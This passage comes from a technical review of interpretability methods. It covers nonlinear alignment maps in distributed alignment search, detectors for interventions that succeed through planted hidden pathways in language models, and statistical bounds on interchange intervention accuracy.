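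Such a map could be extremely complicated, and the proof gives no reason to think gradient descent would find it from a limited number of examples.

### Trained maps on an equality task

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best ones to swap. Orthogonal maps are rotations, possibly with a reflection, as in ordinary DAS. The nonlinear maps are reversible networks, or RevNets, which split the activation into two halves x₁ and x₂ and compute

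y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

F and G are neural networks. However complicated they are, subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ recovers x₂, and subtracting F(x₂) from y₁ then recovers x₁. Adding layers or widening F and G makes the map more powerful.

The first task reused the puzzle about two matching pairs from the earlier explanation of causal abstraction, but with lists of four random numbers instead of shapes. A small network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons got more than 99% of answers right. One candidate algorithm checks both pairs separately, another stores only whether the first pair matches, and a third stores only the first list and does all the comparing later.

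With rotations, the IIA for the first two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher could reasonably infer that the network had already combined the two comparisons by then. With a ten-layer RevNet, the IIA was near its maximum at every layer, so this more powerful map no longer indicated where the network stored the variables.

The most complex RevNets also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, in the best of five runs, when guessing would give about 50%. This is possible because IIA is measured only when activations are patched, and the map influences which activation the later layers then receive. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually came to score as well as the most complex ones.

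The algorithm that stores the first list stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The activations did contain the information, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs had the same activations, and a RevNet could fit more than 99% of a training set of 1,000 patches. With 1.28 million patches, the RevNet never got above 55% even on the patches it was trained on, so it probably lacked the capacity to fit such a complicated map.

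The distances between activations may explain why the map had to be so complicated. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest for inputs that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart. The trained network had nearly merged the activations of inputs whose differences don't matter for the task. So if a map of limited power fails, that can be evidence about the network, even though an unlimited map would have succeeded.

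In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew the right algorithm in advance. P, Q and R are each true if a particular pair of lists matches, and the task is to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which always equals "Q and (P or R)". They trained one network to store the two bracketed values of the first formula in its second layer. From that layer on, rotations gave an almost perfect IIA for this algorithm and about 75% for the other. RevNets removed nearly all of the difference. For a network trained to use the second formula, rotations gave an IIA of about 65% for the wrong algorithm, and RevNets gave a perfect IIA for both.

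I find this result more troubling than the one for random networks because these networks had solved the task and the test inputs were new, yet the flexible map still couldn't distinguish the algorithm they had been trained to use from one they hadn't.

### Names in Pythia models

The second main task was indirect object identification, which also featured in the dispute over GPT-2's dormant pathway. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

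Only the two larger models learned the task, but RevNets could align the algorithm with all four. Before training, with random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. Training lowered the alignment scores of the two smallest models, possibly because their activations concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for a map to recover.

The 410M model began to get the names right at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA from the start of the model's training, before the model could do the task, and a four-layer RevNet did almost as well except for a dip at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

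The map needed therefore became simpler as the model learned. We would expect this if training had given the variable a simple, perhaps linear, encoding. Sutter and colleagues lean toward this interpretation but say they can't justify it formally. They also point out that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

### The dilemma

Researchers may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly if they restrict the map to rotations. But a search over all invertible maps can always succeed in principle, so its success is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Kim's general formulation of nonlinear interventions replaces the linear map with an invertible nonlinear one, and researchers who use it must also choose how powerful to make the map.

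Between these extremes, a high score depends partly on the network and partly on the map, and there is no agreed way to separate their contributions. Starting with rotations is not perfectly safe either, because *Parasite Features* found spurious variables using linear maps.

Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case, using linear maps when there is reason to think the feature is linear and otherwise balancing accuracy against complexity. This advice is sensible but somewhat circular, because researchers often run these tests to find out how the feature is encoded.

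### Testing on new inputs

The lookup table in the two-bit example has no entries for unseen inputs, so testing on new inputs should expose such a map. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the RevNet failed on the untrained 410M model but still worked perfectly on the trained one, where a rotation also did reasonably well. The RevNet's earlier perfect score on the untrained model had apparently depended on names from the training sentences.

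This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but testing on new inputs doesn't always help. The equality task uses random decimals, so practically every test input was new, yet RevNets still scored over 80% on an untrained network. Checking whether two lists match is simple enough that a powerful map can learn to do it from any activation that preserves the lists. New inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its training examples, but they may not reveal that the map has learned to compute the variable on its own.

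The experiment with new names also compared a trained model with an untrained one, but did not compare a right algorithm with a wrong one. A RevNet might fit a wrong algorithm to the trained model and still generalise to new names, as RevNets did for the wrong formula in the P, Q and R task. I would want that tested before relying on generalisation alone.

### What the argument over probes can teach

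Researchers had a similar debate about probes a few years earlier. A linear probe can miss information, while a powerful one can learn the task from any activation that preserves the input. Sutter and colleagues review several proposed solutions and conclude that the debate was never resolved.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task, which gives each word type an arbitrary label and trains the probe to predict it. If the probe predicts both the arbitrary labels and the real ones well, its success on the real labels may just reflect its capacity to memorise. Other researchers proposed reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, or measuring how compactly a probe can describe the labels given the activations.

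Control tasks can also be applied to interventions, as in the *CausalGym* tests with arbitrary answer words. But arbitrary labels mainly test memorisation, so a map could do badly on them and still be able to compute a simple rule, such as whether two lists match.

An untrained network is a better control for that problem because it hasn't learned any algorithm for a map to find. If a map succeeds there, much of that success must come from the map itself. The result depends heavily on the choice of map, though. With an eight-layer RevNet, the 410M model scored about the same before and after training, which would suggest that training had changed nothing. With a one-layer RevNet, it scored clearly higher after training. The smallest Pythia models scored higher before training than after.

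It seems best to choose a map that is too weak to succeed on the untrained network and then try it on the trained one. If the map succeeds there, training has probably made the variable easier to extract and change. This doesn't show that the model computes with the variable, because the comparison doesn't rule out a parasite or a dormant pathway.

Researchers can also restrict a map's form instead of its size, as Csordás and colleagues did with the onion edit. This requires a specific hypothesis about the encoding, which researchers often don't have.

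### Which interventions should count

In their philosophical account of computation, Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that implementing a computation is trivial if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also preserve the causal relations between parts. The theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because its maps preserve those relations for every patch it covers.

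Two circuits for the task with two pairs of shapes illustrate the problem. The ordinary circuit stores whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The odd circuit stores whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer, which it computes from all four shapes. It never stores whether the second pair matches, but the second pair matches exactly when the two stored values agree. If we treat that agreement as the stored result for the second pair, the odd circuit counts as an implementation of the ordinary algorithm.

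The problem appears when we intervene, for example to set "the first pair matches" to true while leaving the second pair alone. In the ordinary circuit, we change one value and the rest follows. In the odd circuit, changing that value has no effect on the output, which depends only on the separately computed answer. We also have to replace the rule for the answer with one that checks only the second pair, so the intervention in effect does the computation that the circuit was supposed to do.

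Geiger and colleagues prefer not to rule out interventions like this. They define implementation relative to a chosen class of maps, and are willing to accept even an unrestricted class, because anyone who has the map can predict and control the result of every intervention it covers. But they deny that every implementation explains something. A good explanation should also predict what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after more training. For example, if a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces is using the general algorithm, the child should also be able to compare arrows pointing up or down.

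There is some evidence that simple maps can meet this standard. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

I find this reply the most useful because it replaces a dispute about the word "implement" with a question that experiments can answer. It leaves open which maps will predict well. Geiger and colleagues expect the best ones to use representations "native to how the system works", and think identifying these will require a better understanding of how networks learn.

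They are less convincing when they find it reassuring that the required maps are hard to learn. They write that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn these maps. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first list, but reversible networks learned near-perfect maps for most of the other algorithms.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field more broadly. Potts, one of the developers of DAS, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good reason for general optimism, but it doesn't help with the dilemma, since the theorem holds even for someone who can observe and change every number in the network. Potts also recommends methods that use analysis to improve models. That would be a harder test for a lookup table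 to pass, because an improvement has to carry over to new inputs.

### Identifiability results from 2026

Ruling out such extreme maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, several algorithms can fit one network, and one algorithm can fit several parts of the same network. Two papers from 2026 try to establish what researchers can still determine.

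Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start from a representation in which each of an algorithm's variables already has its own block of coordinates. They find that the only invertible changes of coordinates that preserve every correspondence between variable and block are those that transform each block separately, however nonlinearly, and then reorder the coordinates.

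Their simplest example has two blocks of one bit each, x₁ and x₂. Suppose we replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same, and keep y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so the value the intervention inserts is no longer fixed and depends on the network's current state.

This suggests that the dilemma is only partly about linearity. The danger comes from mixing blocks, as the codes in the two-bit example did when they put the whole input into both coordinates, while a nonlinear change inside a single block is harmless. However, the result assumes that someone already knows the right blocks, and finding them is the purpose of an alignment map. Mixing isn't proof of an error, because Zaghw and colleagues give an example in which a mixed representation happens to preserve one particular algorithm.

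In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid alignment maps by testing whether two models use the same algorithm, without identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is 0 if its own variants are always more similar, and 1 if they are more similar only half the time, as we would expect if the two models were interchangeable.

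They first tried this on networks built by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms these networks implemented sorted the list, and two counted its entries. The score averaged 0.43 between sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one.

For indirect object identification, earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The scores were consistent with these findings, averaging 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, with some unexplained exceptions such as a relatively high score between Pythia 160M and GPT-2 medium.

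The method still depends on earlier work to identify which components matter. It also measures similarity by how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into the other's. Two models that use the same algorithm could therefore appear to use different algorithms if they encode its variables in nonlinearly different ways.

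## Planted pathways: testing the tests against a known answer

A patch can produce the expected answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Tests for this are hard to check on a pretrained model because there is no known correct answer to compare their results with. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created known answers by building hidden pathways into four language models, then checked which tests detected when a patch had used those pathways. They built on earlier work about when off-distribution activations matter.

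### How ordinary patches leave the natural range

Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin, or about 41% further out than the furthest natural activation.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that if the natural activations form a convex region, swapping coordinates between them always stays inside the region only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The proof uses the fact that every value a coordinate can take belongs to some natural activation, so a researcher can patch in any such value for the first coordinate, then for the second, and so on. If these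 patches never leave the region, it must contain every combination of values, and a convex region with that property is a box.

The theorem applies when a researcher might swap any set of coordinates. If the researcher always swaps the same block, it is enough that every natural value of the block can occur with every natural value of the rest. The weekday circle is not a box, but swapping its whole plane would still produce natural activations if the rest of the activation varied independently of the day. Swapping only the plane's horizontal coordinate would usually produce a point off the circle.

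Real activations rarely have such independence. The researchers tested three common methods on Llama-based models: adding the difference between two class averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching with DAS. They compared the resulting activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one set would have to move to match another set. All three methods produced activations further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. This was true even of the autoencoder, which was only supposed to reproduce its input.

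### Harmless and pernicious departures

An intervention can move an activation outside its natural range without changing the output. Suppose the sign of an activation's second number affects later layers but its size doesn't, and that number tends to be larger when the first one is. Two natural activations might be (1, 1) and (5, 3). Copying the second number of (1, 1) into (5, 3) gives (5, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the second number is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

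A small network from the same paper shows a more serious case. It receives four numbers and has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network classifies an activation as class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class B activation should change its classification to class A.

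| Activation | Input to the hidden units | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first case, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second case, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

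Both edits succeed. The first works entirely through u₃, which is inactive on every natural activation, while the second activates u₁, which the network also uses for natural members of class A. The first edit's departure from natural activations is therefore pernicious for anyone who wants to explain how the network normally recognises class A.

The researchers suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations and checking whether the effect survives. In this network, both edited activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A activations. That average has a sum of zero and the network doesn't treat it as class A, so the check rejects both edits, including the one that used an ordinary unit.

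An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Suppose the network has a third class, C, whose score is u₃ + v − 1, where v is a signal from the rest of the input. After the first edit, the network outputs A if v is below 0.75 and C if it is above. Without the edit, it would output C only if v exceeded 1.25. A researcher who tested only inputs with a small v would miss this side effect, and testing every possible context is impractical.

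Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. The conference talk on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes finding "a" pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. The edit through u₃ supports the first claim but is misleading as evidence for the second.

### Training patches to stay close to natural activations

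The same researchers adapted a training objective called the counterfactual latent loss. If a patch should leave the variables with certain values, natural activations with those values show roughly what the patched activation ought to look like. Let h_CL be their average and h′ the patched activation. The loss is

L = ½‖h′ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine similarity. Training adds a multiple of L to the usual DAS objective. On a price-comparison task in a Llama-based model, small multiples brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA.

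In a small artificial task with ten classes, they applied the loss only to the subspaces DAS had found. Training with this loss alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with either objective. The loss also improved results when they trained an alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the other group.

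That is a practical reason to keep patches close to natural activations, but the researchers acknowledge that a close patch may still not use the normal mechanism. The target can also be poor, like the class A average in the network with three hidden units.

### Four kinds of planted pathway

Liu and Chen worked with GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B, on subject-verb agreement and a task about gender. In each set-up they planted a pathway of 24 units in a layer after the patched one. The pathway did nothing on any benchmark prompt, and they checked that adding it left all the model's natural decisions unchanged. An intervention could still set it off and push the model towards the expected answer. They planted four kinds:

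- A silent pathway uses neurons that are never active on the benchmark prompts.
- A hijack pathway drives normally active neurons beyond their usual range.
- A distributed pathway spreads its out-of-range activity over many neurons.
- An in-range pathway keeps every neuron within its usual range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen had built the pathways, so they could work out how much each one contributed to an answer. They could therefore identify wrong-mechanism successes, in which a patch produces the expected answer through the planted pathway. A good detector should distinguish these from other successful patches without being told where the pathway is.

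### Measuring distance and clamping neurons

One obvious detector measures how far the patched activation is from its nearest natural neighbours. Liu and Chen's own detector looks at later layers instead:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that give the same answer as the patched run.
2. Repeat the patched run, but clamp the neurons, which means moving any value outside its natural range back to the edge of that range.
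3. Measure how much of the answer's lead over the alternative disappears, and divide this by the typical lead on natural prompts.

A score above 1 means that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural lead.

In the network with three hidden units, u₁ reaches at most 0.25 on natural members of class A, u₂ reaches at most 0.5, and u₃ is always zero. Clamping removes the entire effect of the first edit, for a score of 0.5/0.375, or about 1.3. It doesn't change the second edit, which scores 0. Clamping therefore distinguishes two cases that the projection check treats as the same. But it also wouldn't change the hidden activity (0.25, 0.5, 0), because each value is natural on its own, even though u₁ and u₂ are never naturally active together.

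The table gives each detector's AUROC (0.5 is chance) for successful interventions on subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5 7B. The last two columns show the main clamping test and a variant that moves later activity onto nearby natural patterns.

| Planted pathway | Distance at the patched site | Silence only never-active neurons | Clamp every neuron to its range | Move activity onto natural patterns |
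|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Hijack | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Distributed | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Distance did worse than chance on the gender task, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every kind of pathway. Interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the genuine one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change is enough to alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism requires a larger one.

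Across all interventions, including failed ones, distance scored 0.65 to 0.84 at detecting when a silent, hijack or distributed pathway supplied most of the decision. But it fails on the successful interventions alone, and researchers usually draw their conclusions from those.

For the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, the clamping test's score averaged between 0.82 and 1.00 across set-ups on every model. Pooling the interventions on GPT-2's gender task instead gives only 0.68 to 0.77, still well above the scores for distance. Small differences between scores mean little. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 set-up on different hardware, the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

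In-range pathways were much harder to detect. The clamping test scored 0.59 to 0.70 on the Pythia models and 0.39 on Qwen's gender task, but 0.94 on agreement in GPT-2. Moving later activity onto natural patterns helped in several cases, but on Qwen's gender task no detector was reliably better than chance. Few of that task's set-ups had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

### What DAS does with a shortcut

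Liu and Chen next trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. The table shows the percentage of its successes that relied mainly on the silent, hijack or distributed pathway.

| Model | Gender | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 0–7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95–100 | 47–76 |

With a silent pathway in GPT-2, DAS changed the gender answer in 91% of cases. About nine in ten of those successes relied mainly on the pathway, although someone who saw only the 91% figure would reasonably think DAS had found the model's gender variable. DAS used the in-range pathways much less, in 6% to 25% of its successes on the gender task. On the agreement task, DAS mostly ignored the pathways, probably because GPT-2's own signal for agreement is strong.

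To imitate a researcher looking in the wrong place, they then stopped DAS from using either the 32 leading principal components or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. In GPT-2, DAS still changed the gender answer in 12% to 26% of cases when one of the three more visible pathways was present, and every success relied mainly on that pathway. This reproduces the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, in a model where the cause is known.

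Liu and Chen found that it helped to penalise DAS during training when it pushed later MLP activations away from natural patterns for the intended answer. On GPT-2's gender task, the share of successes that relied on the three visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Penalising later layers may work better than the counterfactual latent loss, which applies its penalty at the patched site, where distance failed to identify the wrong-mechanism successes.

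With the penalty, the restricted DAS search succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still went through the three visible pathways. If the real variable lies outside the space DAS can search, a penalty can reduce false successes without making the remaining successes trustworthy.

### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models, adding the indirect object identification task for all of them except Pythia 1.4B. Whole-state patching never scored above 1. For DAS and patches based on class averages, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in any model and task.

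Success in a restricted search does not necessarily mean the result is spurious. When the search excluded only the leading principal component and the original DAS direction in Pythia 6.9B, DAS still succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The model may spread the relevant information over more directions than the search excluded, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

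In Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, 49 of the 154 successful restricted patches on agreement scored above 1 with one component excluded, as did 10 of the 71 on gender. All of them were at the last token in layer 20. The neurons responsible are active on natural prompts, but here their activations were outside their usual range, which resembles a hijack pathway.

These patched activations were also 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural ones as whole-state patches at the same site were. The comparison differs from the one in the planted cases, so the results may not conflict even though they look opposite. Whole-state patches insert natural activations, so a learned patch would tend to be further from natural ones even if it worked through the normal mechanism.

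Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases "candidates" because nobody knows the true mechanism. Clamping can cause later layers to compensate, which makes the measured dependence unreliable.

### From planted pathways to natural ones

Planted pathways can establish which kinds of pathway a detector can catch, but not how often similar pathways arise in training. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The near-absence of high scores in GPT-2 and Pythia is therefore good evidence against strong silent, hijack or distributed pathways at the places tested, but hardly any evidence against in-range ones.

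The result also depends on how strongly Liu and Chen made each pathway affect the answer, because DAS would have been less likely to select a weaker one. The 90% figure shows that DAS will use an easy shortcut when one exists, but it can't be used to estimate the share of published DAS results that are wrong.

Their test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final position. The dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues studied changed the attention patterns of later heads, so the test could miss much of its effect. Finding almost no high scores for indirect objects in unmodified GPT-2 therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result. The test could also miss a parasite feature, since such a feature can stay within the natural range.

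The natural ranges come from the same templated prompts that the researchers patched. A neuron that is silent on all of them might be active on other text. A high score would then show that the response is unusual for this task, not that the model never uses the pathway.

### How certain is an accuracy score?

An IIA of 0.93 is usually an estimate from a sample of patches. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes reporting how uncertain that estimate is. The researcher first has to specify the inputs and interventions that the claim covers, because the score is an average over both.

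If the number of tests is fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says how many will be enough. To be within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to run

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

independent tests. For 95% confidence, an error of at most 5 percentage points requires 738 tests, and an error of at most 1 point requires 18,445.

This guarantee fails if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, whose intervals all contain the true value at once with a chosen probability, however often someone looks. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against each candidate value m. If Y_t is the result of test t and λ_t is a bet chosen beforehand, the gambler's money after n tests is

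K_n(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m))

If m is the true average, the bets are fair and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. We can therefore rule out any m against which the gambler reaches 20 units. This method works especially well when the results vary little, as they do when nearly every patch succeeds.

Asiaee tested it on simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer and agreed with the original on 99.0% of interventions when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped. The betting method needed 64 tests to establish that the true figure was at least 90%, while a sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 1,141. Agreement fell to 68.9% when each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped. Each figure applies only to the interventions used to measure it, so a score needs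 to come with a description of them.

Researchers may also want to focus on patches that seem likely to fail. Asiaee's method allows this by weighting each result to correct for how often the researcher chose that kind of patch, so the average still describes the original set of interventions. In Asiaee's comparisons, however, ordinary random sampling typically needed fewer tests. Researchers who scan many components and report the best one need a further correction, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

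Asiaee says that this addresses estimation, not identification. In the GPT-2 example, more tests could estimate the 91% success rate very precisely without revealing the silent pathway. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem with ordinary activation patching in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The effect of patching one component includes its interactions with the state of the others, so a component that matters only under certain conditions can look irrelevant or too important. A narrower interval would not separate the component's own effect from these interactions.

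### Finding where an explanation holds

An average can also hide that an explanation works for some inputs and fails for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort inputs by which patches between them succeed. They make a graph of the inputs, connecting two if patching in both directions gives the predicted result. They then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to assign new inputs to these groups.

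The simplest example is a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are each true half the time. DAS found a site that seemed to store the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78. Sorting the inputs revealed a group in which "P and Q" was false and the answer was therefore R, so the site was probably storing R rather than the final answer.

A short calculation supports this. If the site stores only R, a patch gives the wrong result when R is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "P and Q". R is false half the time, and "P and Q" is true a quarter of the time, so the chance of a wrong result is

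½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 0.1875

The predicted IIA is about 0.81, close to the observed 0.78. The researchers then added "P and Q" to the hypothesis as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which recovered the rest of the algorithm.

They also used whole-state patching to test how Gemma 2 2B finds a person in a list of ten short descriptions, such as who filled a cup with beer. They hypothesized that the model looks the person up by position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three positions and the last one. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features picked out a set of new inputs on which the IIA was 98%.

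High accuracy within a group can be trivial, however. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers looked for a subspace that represents the language spoken in a city, and the overall IIA was only 14.3%. Sorting produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a patch that did nothing would also score well. Patches between languages, which test the hypothesis, mostly failed. Comparing each group's IIA with that of a patch that does nothing would show how much of the group's accuracy comes from the intervention.
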